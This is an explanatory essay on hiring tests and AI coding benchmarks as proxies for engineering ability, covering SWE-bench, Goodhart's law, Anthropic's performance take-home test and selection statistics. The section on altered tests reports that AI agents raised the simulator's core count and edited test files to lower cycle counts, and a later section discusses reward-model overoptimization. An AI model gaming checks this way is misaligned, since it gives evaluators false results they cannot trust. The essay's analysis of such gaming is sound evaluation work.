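# Test Scores as Proxies for Engineering Ability: Hiring Tests and AI Coding Benchmarks

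## What hiring tests and coding benchmarks are meant to measure

Employers test software engineers before hiring them, and companies that build or buy AI models test how well the models write code. Hiring tests range from short timed puzzles to work-sample tests, in which candidates do work similar to the job. A work-sample test that candidates do unsupervised, usually within a time limit, is called a take-home test. Companies usually test AI models with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. People then use the scores from these tests and benchmarks to make decisions.

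An employer might give candidates a slow program for a simulated processor, ask them to speed it up, and hire the one whose version finishes in the fewest cycles, or steps of the processor's clock. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has recruited engineers with a test of this kind since early 2024. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, by the test's designer, Tristan Hume, reports that more than 1,000 candidates have completed it. Similarly, a software company that wants an AI model for its programmers might adopt the one with the highest benchmark score.

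### Proxy, construct, criterion

The employer wants someone who will do the job well for years, and the software company wants code that it can keep. Both qualities are hard to measure directly, so the cycle count and the benchmark score serve as proxies for them. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) argue in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that any metric is a proxy.

Psychologists call the ability a test is meant to measure the construct. Nobody can measure it directly, as they can height, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes the same point about the capabilities of AI models. People can observe a later outcome that the score should predict, called the criterion. This might be a supervisor's rating of a new hire after a year, or the share of a model's pull requests (proposed code changes) that a project's maintainers accept.

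The validity coefficient is the correlation between score and criterion. To compute it, the employer measures how many standard deviations each hire's score and rating are above or below average, multiplies the two numbers, and averages the products over all hires. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means that score and rating have no linear relationship and 1 means that they rise together in a perfect straight line. A lower cycle count is better, so a useful cycle-count test would have a negative coefficient, and researchers would normally reverse the scale. The same calculation works for AI models, with one score and one acceptance rate per model.

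Often no criterion is available. Researchers can then check whether several tests of the same construct agree, and whether they agree less with tests of other constructs. The simplest model behind this check treats the score on benchmark *i* as λᵢθ + eᵢ, where θ is the ability that the benchmarks share, λᵢ is how strongly benchmark *i* depends on it, and eᵢ is everything else, including chance. Agreement alone does not show what θ is. Five coding benchmarks might agree because they all reward practice with the same format, which is why the comparison with tests of other constructs matters.

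Messick argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, a 1995 article that shaped the modern view, that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. A low cycle count, for example, may be good evidence that someone can optimize a small program in an afternoon but weak evidence that they can run a large project.

### How SWE-bench builds and scores a task

Much of the evidence on AI coding concerns *SWE-bench*, a benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built with tasks meant to be closer to real engineering than the short, self-contained exercises then in use. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. They kept a pull request only if the maintainers had merged it, it resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and it changed the project's tests.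 They then ran those tests before and after applying the human fix, and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, about one in forty of the pull requests collected.

For each task, the model receives the text of the issue, 195 words on average, and the codebase as it stood before the fix, typically thousands of files. It must return a patch, a file listing the lines to remove and add. The grader is a program that applies the patch and runs the tests. Some are the fail-to-pass tests that came with the human fix and that the model has not seen. The others, a median of 51 per task, check that the patch has not broken anything that worked before. A task counts as resolved only if the patch applies and all the tests pass, and the model's score is the percentage of tasks resolved. The human fix, called the gold patch, is the reference solution, but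 a model may solve the problem differently.

One of the 2023 results shows how strict the rule is. An issue in Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, concerned the formatting of a section headed "Other Parameters" when a certain setting was on. A model the researchers had trained edited the correct function, but wrote the change as if the setting were always on. A test with the setting off failed, so the attempt received no credit.

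A SWE-bench score also depends on the harness, the software that runs the model and records the result. The models tested in 2023 could not take in a whole codebase, so a search program chose which files to show them. Claude 2 resolved about 2% of the tasks with the files the search program chose, and 4.8% when the researchers gave it the files that the human fix had changed.

OpenAI and the SWE-bench team later produced a revised set, SWE-bench Verified. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) lists the problems it was meant to address as overly specific tests, vague issue descriptions and complicated set-up.

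### What the job involves, and how much of it a test shows

Besides writing code that runs, engineers have to understand systems that other people built, find the causes of faults, design new parts, judge whether a result is correct, work with colleagues, and leave code that someone else can maintain. AI now writes much of the code at Anthropic, and Hume describes the performance engineers' remaining work there as hard debugging, systems design, performance analysis, finding ways to verify that systems are correct, and simplifying Claude's code. Hume adds that this work is hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context.

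The common tests differ in how much of this they let anyone see.

| Part of the job | Timed puzzle, with an interviewer watching | Take-home test scored by cycle count | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding an existing system | Very little; the problem is self-contained | Some, in one small system | Yes, in large codebases |
| Debugging | Mostly the candidate's own slips | Yes, particularly if the starting code has a bug | Yes; many issues are bug reports |
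| Design | Choice of algorithm | Structure of one program | Little; most fixes are small |
| Judging correctness | Some, if the candidate explains the checks | Indirectly, through the final result | Indirectly, through the hidden tests |
| Working with others | Some, in conversation | None | None |
| Maintainable code | Rarely | None, unless a person reads the code | None |

The entries in the take-home column are mostly due to the extra time and privacy. Hume points out that engineers seldom face a deadline of under an hour. A normal 50-minute interview leaves little time to learn an unfamiliar system or build a debugging tool. A take-home test gives candidates time for both, and they can work in their own editor with nobody watching. But if the test is scored only by cycle count, a tangled program that finishes in 1,500 cycles scores higher than a clean one that takes 1,510.

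SWE-bench matches the job most closely in the first two rows and less closely in the rest. Its gold patches change 33 lines in 1.7 files on average, so the tasks require little design on the scale of a new system. Jimenez and colleagues also noticed that many of the human fixes improved the structure of the code and prevented future problems, but the scoring rule gives no credit for these improvements.

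### Two faults a test can have

The gaps in the table are cases of what Messick calls construct underrepresentation, in which the test leaves out part of the ability. A hiring example is an interview puzzle that never requires a candidate to read someone else's code. For AI, the plainest example is readability. Jimenez and colleagues looked closely at 11 patches from two early models and found basic Python that made little use of the project's existing code and did little to match its style. A maintainer might well object to such a patch, but it would get full credit if it passed the tests. Eleven patches are too few to show how common this was, but the scoring rule leaves out readability in any case.

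A score can also reflect something other than the ability being tested, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance. This can lower or raise scores. A candidate who solves problems well alone may freeze when an interviewer is watching and score poorly. Another may score well because they saw the same puzzle last week. Messick's example of an inflated score is a musician whose sight-reading exam happens to use a piece they have already practiced. The equivalent for an AI model is contamination, which means that a benchmark's tasks or solutions appear in its training data.

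The required answer format can keep a model from showing its ability, much as nerves can for a person. Human engineers do not normally write patches by hand, since a tool computes the patch from their edits. The first models tested on SWE-bench had to write the patch text themselves, and fewer than half of Claude 2's attempts gave a patch that the software could apply. Writing whole files instead was even harder for Claude 2, and its score on tasks where it already had the right files fell from 4.8% to 2.2% when the researchers tried this.

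Whether a factor is irrelevant depends on the construct being measured, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Messick observes that skill in communicating mathematics looks like noise in a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of broader mathematical competence. The same is true of talking through a solution in front of a stranger. An employer who wants a programmer to work alone should treat the effect of nerves as error, while one hiring for a job that consists largely of explaining code to clients has some reason to count it.

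### Goodhart's law

Once scores decide who gets hired or which model sells, people will try to raise them. The best-known statement of what follows comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation and needed a more manageable target. Each tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975, many of those relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recounts this in an encyclopedia entry, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), and concedes that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have weakened the relationships anyway. But the breakdown seemed worst in the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

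Goodhart's Law holds that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart presented the idea at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers the next year and traces the first mention of "Goodhart's Law" to one of them, a study of Britain's experience that Goodhart later reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). Goodhart meant the law as a throwaway line, based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis.

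The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar view of social statistics in a 1976 paper, reprinted in 2011. The more people use an indicator to make social decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. In one case that resembles a hiring test, schools in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators if teachers aimed at general competence, but he suspected similar distortions wherever institutions use tests as entrance examinations. He took the evidence of these distortions seriously but called it mostly anecdotal.

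Most people now quote Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about the audit of British universities. Her wording is stronger than the evidence requires, because a measure can lose some of its value and remain worth having. Here, Goodhart's law means the milder observation that a measure tends to become less informative once people select on it or aim at it. Later theorists have distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, only one of which involves anyone gaming the measure.

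A score can also be a poor measure when no one is trying to raise it. Thomas and Uminsky describe a medical case in which researchers used a model to find the factors in patients' records that best predicted a stroke. Accidental injuries and colonoscopies were among the strongest predictors. The records included only diagnosed strokes, so the model had largely picked out people who see doctors often.

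Benchmarks can have this kind of fault when they are first released. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviews 445 articles on language-model benchmarks. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), it found that 27% of the benchmarks included material chosen for convenience. SWE-bench covered only Python and gave no credit for readable code even before any developer had trained a model with it in mind.

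Telling the two problems apart takes evidence from more than one date. If a puzzle's validity coefficient was near zero when an employer first used it, the puzzle was a bad choice, and stopping candidates from rehearsing will not fix it. If the coefficient started high and fell as preparation guides spread, that suggests Goodhart's law, provided that the job and the mix of applicants stayed much the same. Fresh questions might then restore some of the test's validity.

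## A case history: Anthropic's take-home test for performance engineers

In November 2023 Anthropic was preparing to train Claude 3 Opus and was spending much more than before on accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run AI models. It had too few performance engineers, the people who make programs run faster on those chips. Tristan Hume posted a call for applicants on Twitter, and more promising people applied than the company had time to interview. So Hume spent two weeks building a take-home test to pick out the best of them. Anthropic has since replaced the test twice, each time because a new Claude model had caught up with the applicants. Hume published the story on January 21, 2026.

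### The machine and the task

Hume wrote the simulated processor in Python, with features resembling those of Google's TPU accelerators. The score is a cycle count, so the speed of the candidate's computer does not affect it.

A simple processor carries out one instruction per cycle, but the simulated one can carry out many if the programmer arranges them so that none depends on another's result. *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (sambhavg, 2026) lists what fits into one cycle: 12 arithmetic operations on single numbers, six operations that each work on eight numbers, two reads from main memory, two writes to it, and one instruction of a kind that includes choosing between values. Programmers try to fill as many of these slots as they can, and they also have to decide what to keep in a working memory that holds only 1,536 numbers.

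The program sends 256 numbers down a binary tree, in which each node holds a random number and leads to two more nodes below it. At each node, the program combines the traveling number with the node's and scrambles the result with a fixed formula. The traveling number then goes left if the outcome is even and right if it is odd. Each number takes 16 steps, but the tree has only 11 levels, so a number that reaches the bottom starts again from the top. Hume kept deep learning out of the task because most performance engineers had not worked in the field yet and could learn it on the job.

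The reads from memory explain much of what happened later. Each of the 256 numbers needs a node's value at each of its 16 steps, which makes 4,096 reads. At two per cycle, they take 2,048 cycles, however well the programmer packs everything else. The program can avoid some of these reads near the top of the tree, where there are few nodes. All 256 numbers start at the same node, so the program can read its value once and reuse it. One level down there are only two possible values, and the program can hold both in working memory and choose between them.

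sambhavg's published solution does this for the top four levels. Every number passes through those levels twice, so the trick removes eight of the 16 rounds of reads and lowers the limit from 2,048 cycles to 1,024. But choosing uses other slots, and the number of values to choose among doubles with each level. A February 2026 blog post, *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, treats the balance between reading and choosing as the central problem. According to the post, a program can usefully replace more than 280 of the 512 eight-value reads, enough to bring the total below 1,000 cycles.

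### Version 1: four hours, with AI allowed

Hume wanted the test to resemble the job, be enjoyable and require no narrow expertise. It also had to separate strong candidates from very strong ones, so Hume wanted a wide spread of scores and more possible improvements than anyone could finish, and avoided problems that depend on a single insight. Anthropic normally asks candidates to do take-home tests without AI, but Hume allowed it for this one. Long problems were harder for AI to solve completely, so candidates could use the tools they would have at work and still need their own skills.

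The starting program did one thing at a time and contained a bug. Candidates had to find the bug first, which gave them a reason to build debugging tools. As a warm-up, they then spread the work over several processor cores. After that, they could choose to work on either the eight-at-a-time operations or packing instructions together. A low count on version 1 therefore reflected skill at debugging and reading unfamiliar code as well as at optimization. Many candidates kept working past the four hours because they enjoyed it. The best untimed entries included small compilers that arranged the instructions automatically.

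The test stayed the same until mid-2025, but the AI models candidates could use improved. By May of that year, according to Hume, more than half of the candidates would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A middling result had become weak evidence of a candidate's ability, even though nobody had leaked the problem or broken a rule. Hume then tried a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4, which beat almost every result people had achieved in four hours.

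In 2023, Hume had also designed a live interview question to depend more on problem solving than on knowledge. Claude 3 Opus had already solved the first part and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the second. Anthropic still uses the question because its other live questions are not AI-resistant either.

### Version 2: two hours, from a faster start

The problem still had room for improvement beyond Claude Opus 4's solution, so Hume used the model to find where it began to struggle and made that the new starting point. The new starter program took 18,532 cycles, about an eighth of the 147,734 for the starter in the version Anthropic later released publicly. Hume also wrote cleaner code, added features to the machine, and removed the extra cores, because Claude had already solved that part and it slowed candidates down without revealing much about them.

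Version 2 gave candidates less credit for debugging and writing a lot of code, and more for clever optimizations, starting roughly where Opus 4 stopped finding them. A candidate's result probably depended more on having the right idea in time, a kind of luck Hume had tried to limit in the original design.

Hume cut the time limit from four hours to two because candidates had trouble finding a free half-day, which held up hiring for weeks. The shorter limit must also have affected the scores. People typically spend half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem before they optimize anything, so those who grasp a new system quickly have a larger advantage than they had with four hours.

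The new version worked for several months. Then Hume watched a pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 attempt it in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model write and run programs. The model passed the hiring threshold in under an hour, then stopped because it had concluded that memory speed made further progress impossible. Most people reach the same conclusion. After Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, it found a way around the memory limit and kept improving its solution. At two hours, it matched the best human result for that time limit. The person who set that result had relied heavily on Claude 4.

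In November 2025 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* made a stronger claim, that the model had "scored higher than any human candidate ever" within the two hours. A footnote explains that this result came from running several attempts in parallel and selecting among them, and that with no time limit the model matched the best-ever human candidate. This seems to conflict with Hume's statement two months later that the fastest human solution was substantially better than anything Claude had achieved. The two statements agree only if the footnote means the best candidate working within two hours, which Anthropic did not specify.

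### The published cycle counts

In January 2026 Anthropic released the original test as an open challenge with no time limit. Candidates start from the slowest program, as in version 1, but use the machine from version 2, so the cycle counts are comparable. In the notes that accompany the code, Anthropic (2026) listed its models' results, all from runs that began at 18,532 cycles.

| Cycles | Program | Conditions |
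|---|---|---|
| 147,734 | Starter code, public version | No optimization |
| 18,532 | Starter code, version 2 | Partly optimized |
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4 | Many hours in Anthropic's harness |
| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Casual Claude Code session; about equal to the best human result in two hours |
| 1,579 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Two hours in the harness |
| 1,548 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than two hours in the harness |
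| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the harness |
| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved harness |

The harness is software that lets a model spend far more computation on a problem than in an ordinary session. Opus 4.5 appears four times, and its count falls by nearly a quarter from the casual session to the improved harness. The older Sonnet 4.5, given many extra hours, did better than Opus 4.5 did in a two-hour run. Ranking the models therefore requires knowing the conditions as well as the counts.

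Claude Opus 4's result of 2,164 cycles is just above the 2,048 that the full set of memory reads requires, so the model may never have found a way to avoid them. dmytro's *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve* describes an automated search in which Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revised its own programs. After 15 rounds, the best program took 2,160 cycles, almost the same as Claude Opus 4's.

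Later results come mostly from a public leaderboard that began as a community project and is now hosted by the investment firm Paradigm. By July 2026 Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* listed 999 cycles for Claude Fable 5, from a single four-hour run at the highest effort setting. That is twice the time of version 2, but the scoring is stricter in one respect, because Paradigm repeats each test with nine new sets of random numbers and keeps the worst count. Paradigm warns that its model results are single data points and that others may not be able to reproduce them. Results for the same model can differ widely, as with GLM 5.2, which is listed at 1,990 cycles after three hours and 1,404 after 48.

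Fable 5 may have had another advantage over Opus 4.5, because its training data could have included either of two published solutions. By February 2026, sambhavg had published a full explanation of a solution that takes 1,218 cycles, and Battistela had fully explained one that takes 1,158 in *Beating Claude at the Kernel Optimization Challenge*. Battistela's entry was only 32nd on the community leaderboard at the time, so other entrants were already closer to 1,000 cycles, with or without AI. By late November 2026, Paradigm had counted 667 players and 14,165 runs, but its summary of the challenge gave no newer best score.

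### Why Hume did not ban AI

Once Opus 4.5 could match the best applicants, some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI from the test. Hume saw that a ban would be hard to enforce, and also objected that people still did vital work at Anthropic using AI, so they should have some way to distinguish themselves under the same conditions. A ban would have restored the spread of scores, but the test would have measured how people work without tools they would use every day.

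Other colleagues proposed still allowing AI but passing only candidates who did much better than Claude Code alone. Hume doubted that two hours were enough for this. Claude would be optimizing while the candidate was still reading, and a candidate who tried to steer it would understand each change only after Claude had made it. The best strategy might be to let Claude work alone, and the test would then mostly measure Claude's ability.

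### Giving up realism

Hume based his first replacement test on one of the trickiest optimizations he had done at Anthropic. The task was to transpose a block of data, turning its rows into columns, without causing bank conflicts, which occur when several requests go to the same section of memory at once and have to wait for each other. Claude built a simplified version of this problem for the test in under a day. Opus 4.5 then solved it in a way Hume had not considered, by reorganizing the whole computation so that the data did not need transposing.

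That shortcut would not have worked in the real case, so Hume changed the problem to rule it out. Claude made progress but missed the most efficient solution. Hume, still doubtful, gave it a larger thinking budget, and it solved the problem completely, including the bank conflicts. In hindsight, Hume thought choosing this problem had been a mistake. Engineers on many kinds of hardware have struggled with transposition, and their work gave Claude a great deal of training material. Claude could draw on that work, whereas Hume had worked out the solution from first principles. The problem could have been a good test of reasoning for a person new to it but much easier for a model that had already seen it.

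For version 3, Hume turned to Zachtronics programming games. In one, *Shenzhen I/O*, players write programs for several small chips that each hold about ten instructions and can store only one or two values. Hume wrote a set of puzzles with a similarly tiny instruction set. Candidates try to solve each puzzle with as few instructions as possible, so the test no longer uses a cycle count. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume tried on it. Colleagues who knew the puzzles less well than Hume could still beat Opus 4.5 on the full set.

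The new test leaves out the large, varied problem and the resemblance to real accelerators, and puts more weight on reasoning under unfamiliar rules. Hume also left out debugging tools on purpose, so candidates have to judge whether to add some print statements or spend a few minutes having a model build a proper debugger.

Using several separate puzzles may also make the score depend less on luck. If chance adds an independent error with standard deviation σ to each of *n* equally weighted puzzles, the error in their average has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*. With nine puzzles, that would be a third of σ. Hume says only that the variance might be lower and does not give the number of puzzles.

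Hume regretted losing the realism of the original but concluded that it "may be a luxury we no longer have". The reasoning is that a realistic task resembles the code and discussions that models learn from. An unfamiliar task avoids this, and Hume argues that it still has something in common with the job because it simulates novel work. That is plausible for engineers who have to program new kinds of chips. It is harder to see how small puzzles would show whether someone can design a large system or simplify Claude's code, both of which Hume says the team now does.

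The original test was only partly realistic. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* points out that every instruction on the simulated machine finishes in one cycle and that the machine has no caches, the small stores of recently used data that make the speed of real memory hard to predict. The program also has no branches or loops. The post still calls the test "an OK proxy" for compiler engineering, preferably without a time limit. So Hume gave up some realism by moving to puzzles, but less than comparing the puzzles with a real chip would suggest.

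An unusual format also doesn't guarantee that models will keep failing. In November 2026, Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* reported results for 16 models on *TIS-100*, another Zachtronics game, in which players spread a program over 12 tiny processors. Each model got one attempt at each of 55 puzzles, with 10 to 45 minutes per puzzle. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra solved all 55. Players had been refining their programs for a decade, but across 18 puzzles the models found 133 solutions that no program on the players' leaderboard had equaled or beaten on speed and both measures of size at once. Three of these solutions set outright speed records.

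These puzzles differ from Hume's, so the comparison is imperfect. The experimenters withheld the leaderboard during the test, but the models could have been trained on years of public solutions to *TIS-100*. The models were also better at solving puzzles than at optimizing their solutions, and even the two leading models fell well short of the players' records on average. Still, the strangeness of this kind of game protects a test much less than it did in January 2026, when Hume already wondered how long version 3 would last.

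Another hiring manager at Anthropic went further, announcing in October that candidates for their teams would no longer have coding interviews (Rieseberg, 2026, *Hunger beats tenure*). Rieseberg wrote that small coding challenges had once been "a weak but useful predictor" of success there, but that Claude is now better at them and the most effective engineers succeed regardless of how well they do on such tests.

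### One count, different routes

People have earned nearly identical scores on the public version through very different kinds of work. Anthropic invites anyone who gets below 1,487 cycles, Opus 4.5's best result at launch, to send in their code and preferably a résumé. In *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge*, Tejo describes getting below that threshold after at first having no idea what the words meant. Tejo had never worked with this type of processor and learned about it by questioning AI chatbots, writing the code and asking for further improvements.

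At about 2,700 cycles the chatbots stopped being much help, and Claude Code could not make progress alone either. Tejo worked out several ideas the models had missed and had Claude Code implement them in a large rewrite, which brought the count to 1,514. Tejo then noticed that the model had set the batch size poorly, and changing that one line brought the count to 1,474.

Tejo's program scored 1,474 cycles, Opus 4.5 reached 1,487 by itself after 11.5 hours, and an intermediate version of sambhavg's solution scored 1,498. An employer looking only at these counts would see little difference, but the programs are evidence of different things. Tejo showed persistence, an ability to learn quickly and good judgment about when a model was wrong. The write-up by sambhavg describes building a custom compiler step by step and mentions no help from AI. An employer can't tell from the scores how much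 Tejo could have done without a model, or how much sambhavg could have done with one.

General-purpose software can do well too. Baidya, who wrote a tutorial series on the challenge, reports that an extension to tinygrad, an existing machine-learning tool, reached 1,340 cycles with fairly generic code. The company behind tinygrad then offered a job to anyone who could beat that score with a "beautiful" pull request. Someone has to read the code to judge its beauty, which the cycle count doesn't measure.

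### The altered tests

A low cycle count can also come from changing the test. Every entry below 1,300 cycles that Anthropic received on the first day after the release was invalid, because a language model had modified the tests to make the problem easier. Someone who looked only at the cycle count might not have noticed the change.

The simulator still contains code for running several processor cores, left over from version 1, but the public version deliberately sets the number to one. In an example from Anthropic's notes, a model finds this code and rewrites its program to divide the work among cores. When the cycle count does not improve, the model traces this to the setting and raises it, as if fixing a bug. The program now finishes in fewer cycles, but on a machine with more cores than the test allows.

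This can resemble ordinary debugging, a skill that version 1 was meant to reward, except that the model mistakenly changes parts of the system that are off limits. Anthropic responded the same day by advising people to tell their AI agents not to change the tests folder. It also asked entrants to run a command that lists any changes to that folder, take their score from the official test program, and confirm that they had done both. The folder holds a separate copy of the simulator for scoring. Shortly before, Anthropic had replaced a link with this copy so that edits to the simulator elsewhere would not affect scoring.

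These checks depend on the entrant to run them. Paradigm's leaderboard instead runs the submitted code only to produce a list of instructions, then executes them on its own simulator, so changing the number of cores in an entrant's own copy would not affect the score. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* argues that weaknesses in the original harness matter little for hiring, because a human reviewer can easily spot a cheat. That is reasonable when an engineer will read the code of a few candidates, but a leaderboard with thousands of entries needs an automatic check.

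### How well the test picked engineers

Hume judges that the original test worked well. In the best-known example, one applicant from the first group scored far above everyone else and was hired, starting in early February 2024. The new hire immediately began speeding up Anthropic's programs and found a way around a compiler bug that was holding up a launch. The bug occurred when calculating positions in large blocks of data produced numbers too big for 32 bits. This work is close to what the test imitates, so it is good evidence that a high score could identify the right kind of person. But one success, chosen afterward, cannot show how often high scorers did well.

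Anthropic has hired dozens of the more than 1,000 people who completed the test, and Hume credits the test with helping to find most of the performance engineering team. These figures show that the company relied on the test, but they would be much the same if the score were a poor predictor, because a team that hires through a test will end up consisting largely of people who passed it. Anthropic may also have used interviews and other information to filter out weak candidates, which would then account for part of the hires' later success.

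The hires straight from undergraduate study are more informative. Several became some of the team's strongest engineers, though their limited experience would have given Anthropic little reason to choose them from their résumés. In those cases, Anthropic seems to have learned something new from the test. Hume does not say how many other new graduates scored equally well and then struggled.

Hume gives no validity coefficient for any version of the test and no follow-up of the applicants Anthropic rejected, some of whom may have become excellent performance engineers elsewhere. A coefficient for the hires alone would be hard to interpret, because they all scored well and their scores therefore vary less than those of all applicants. If the people assessing the hires' work already knew their test scores, that knowledge could also have influenced the assessments.

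Most of this evidence comes from version 1, which about 1,000 people took before Opus 4 overtook it. We cannot assume it applies to version 3, a set of short puzzles that tests different skills and that candidates solve with much stronger AI tools. Hume reports that version 3 scores agree well with the quality of candidates' past work, though he gives no figure, and that one of Anthropic's most capable engineers has outscored every candidate so far. Both are encouraging early signs, but neither shows whether candidates with higher scores do the job better after Anthropic hires them.

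## Theory: why a high score promises less ability than it seems to

Anthropic has not published a follow-up of the people who took its test, but an employer can use statistics and economics to get some idea of what to expect from high scorers. People with the highest scores are usually less able than their scores suggest, even when nobody cheats. Being more selective or raising the stakes can widen the gap between score and ability, and under some conditions an employer would do better to hire people who scored somewhat below the top.

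### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that people often lump together. In the paper's set-up, someone pursues a goal by accepting every case in which a proxy metric reaches a threshold, such as the pass mark on a hiring test.

Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect the most fundamental of the four because it occurs with any inexact metric. Scores depend partly on ability and partly on luck, so people who reach a high pass mark tend to have more than the usual amount of both. For example, a candidate's interview question might happen to resemble last week's work. The same thing happens with AI models. If 20 equally good models each have an even chance of solving any of a benchmark's 500 tasks, the top scorer will typically land about four percentage points above its true level by luck alone.

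In the extremal mechanism, a relationship that holds over the usual range of scores fails at very high scores. A candidate who solves a puzzle in ten minutes is probably a more fluent programmer than one who needs forty, but a candidate who solves it in one minute has probably seen it before. Similarly, if 5% of a benchmark's tasks have faulty tests that reject correct fixes, a rise from 50% to 60% would still suggest a better model, but a score of 99% would suggest that the model had learned what the hidden tests require.

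In the causal mechanism, someone raises the metric in a way that doesn't advance the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI, gives the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. An employer might notice that its best engineers are good at puzzles and pay for puzzle lessons for everyone else. Their scores would rise, but their work would improve only if puzzle practice had helped make the best engineers good.

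*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI involving reward models, which are programs that learn to predict how people would rate an AI model's answers. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favor length. A developer who then picks answers by their predicted rating will get longer ones that are no better. A benchmark graded by such a program would have the same fault. According to the paper, this effect would probably look much like the regressional effect in experiments, so a developer could have trouble telling from the scores alone which effect was present.

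The adversarial mechanism involves another party whose goals differ from the tester's. A candidate might pay someone else to do a take-home test, or a developer might train a model on a benchmark's answers in order to advertise the score. This can happen without any intent to harm. The AI agents that altered the tests in Anthropic's open challenge had instructions to lower the cycle count, which is a different goal from showing how well someone can optimize a program.

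According to *Embedded Agency*, the four effects tend to appear in roughly this order as selection gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. If that is right, the fact that a test worked well when little depended on its scores is weak evidence that it will keep working once jobs or sales depend on them.

### How much performance to expect from a high score

The regressional effect is the easiest to calculate. Let S be test scores and P be job performance, each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let r be their correlation. We assume that S and P are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and the relationship between them is a straight line plus random scatter.

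Now write P = rS + E, where E is whatever part of performance is left over. The covariance of E with S is r − r × 1 = 0, so the two are uncorrelated. For jointly normal variables this also makes them independent, and knowing someone's score therefore gives no information about their E, which averages zero. The expected performance of a person with score s is then

E[P | S = s] = rs.

A group's average performance is likewise r times its average score. If scores follow a bell curve, the average score of the top fraction α is the height of the curve at the pass mark divided by α. This is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean for the top 10% and 2.67 for the top 1%.

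Follow-up studies of hires put the validity coefficient of work-sample tests at about 0.33. With that value, the top 10% of scorers perform on average 0.58 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 1% perform 0.88 above it. An employer who hires from the top 1% instead of the top 10% gets people whose scores are 0.91 standard deviations higher on average, but whose performance is only 0.30 higher.

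That is still much better than hiring at random, which gives an average of zero. Under the same assumptions, about 27% of the top tenth of scorers and 18% of the top hundredth would perform below the average applicant, compared with half of those hired at random. So a test with a coefficient of 0.33 is well worth using, as long as the employer does not expect candidates to be as exceptional as their scores.

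Multiplying a score by r removes the predictable disappointment, but it doesn't help the employer choose, because it shrinks every score in the same proportion and keeps the candidates in the same order. The order can change if the employer knows more about the errors. *Embedded Agency* imagines a quality with a standard deviation of 1 and a measurement that is always exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. A reading of 11 then almost certainly means a true value of 1, because the alternative is 21. By the same reasoning, a reading of 9.5 means −0.5 and a reading of −9 means 1, so −9 is a better result than 9.5. Similarly, an employer who knew that having seen a leaked puzzle adds a large and fairly constant bonus to a score could often work out who had seen it and subtract the bonus.

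### What preparation does to the score

Suppose a score is the sum of ability and luck, which are independent and each have a variance of 1. The score has a variance of 2, and its correlation with ability is 1/√2, or 0.71. The top 10% of scorers have an average ability of 0.71 × 1.75 = 1.24.

Now suppose that candidates also prepare, and that preparation adds an amount to each score that is unrelated to ability or luck and has a variance of 2. The variance of the score rises to 4, and its correlation with ability falls to 1/√4 = 0.50. The top 10% now have an average ability of 0.88. To get that average back to 1.24, the employer would have to take only the top 1.7%, which would require about six times as many applicants for each hire.

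Before anyone prepared, the top tenth scored 2.48 points above the average applicant, half of it from ability and half from luck. After everyone has prepared, the top tenth scores 3.51 points above the average, with 0.88 from ability, 0.88 from luck and 1.75 from preparation. An employer who sees only the scores would think the second group of finalists more able than the first, when it is less able.

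Preparation lowers the correlation only when it raises some candidates' scores more than others'. If every candidate gained the same number of points from practice, the correlation would stay at 0.71, which is a reason to give everyone the same practice material. Likewise, if training on tasks in a benchmark's format raised every model's score equally, the ranking would be as informative as before. In practice, the amount of training and the benefit from it probably vary between models, and buyers seldom know by how much.

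### When harder selection does harm

In the calculations so far, a higher pass mark always gives abler people, even if the gains are smaller than the scores suggest. This depends on the bell curve, on which very large errors are extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examine what happens without that assumption. They write

measure = goal + discrepancy,

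treat the discrepancy as independent of the goal, and ask what the goal looks like among the cases with the highest measures. The answer depends on the tail of the discrepancy, or how quickly its probability falls as it gets larger.

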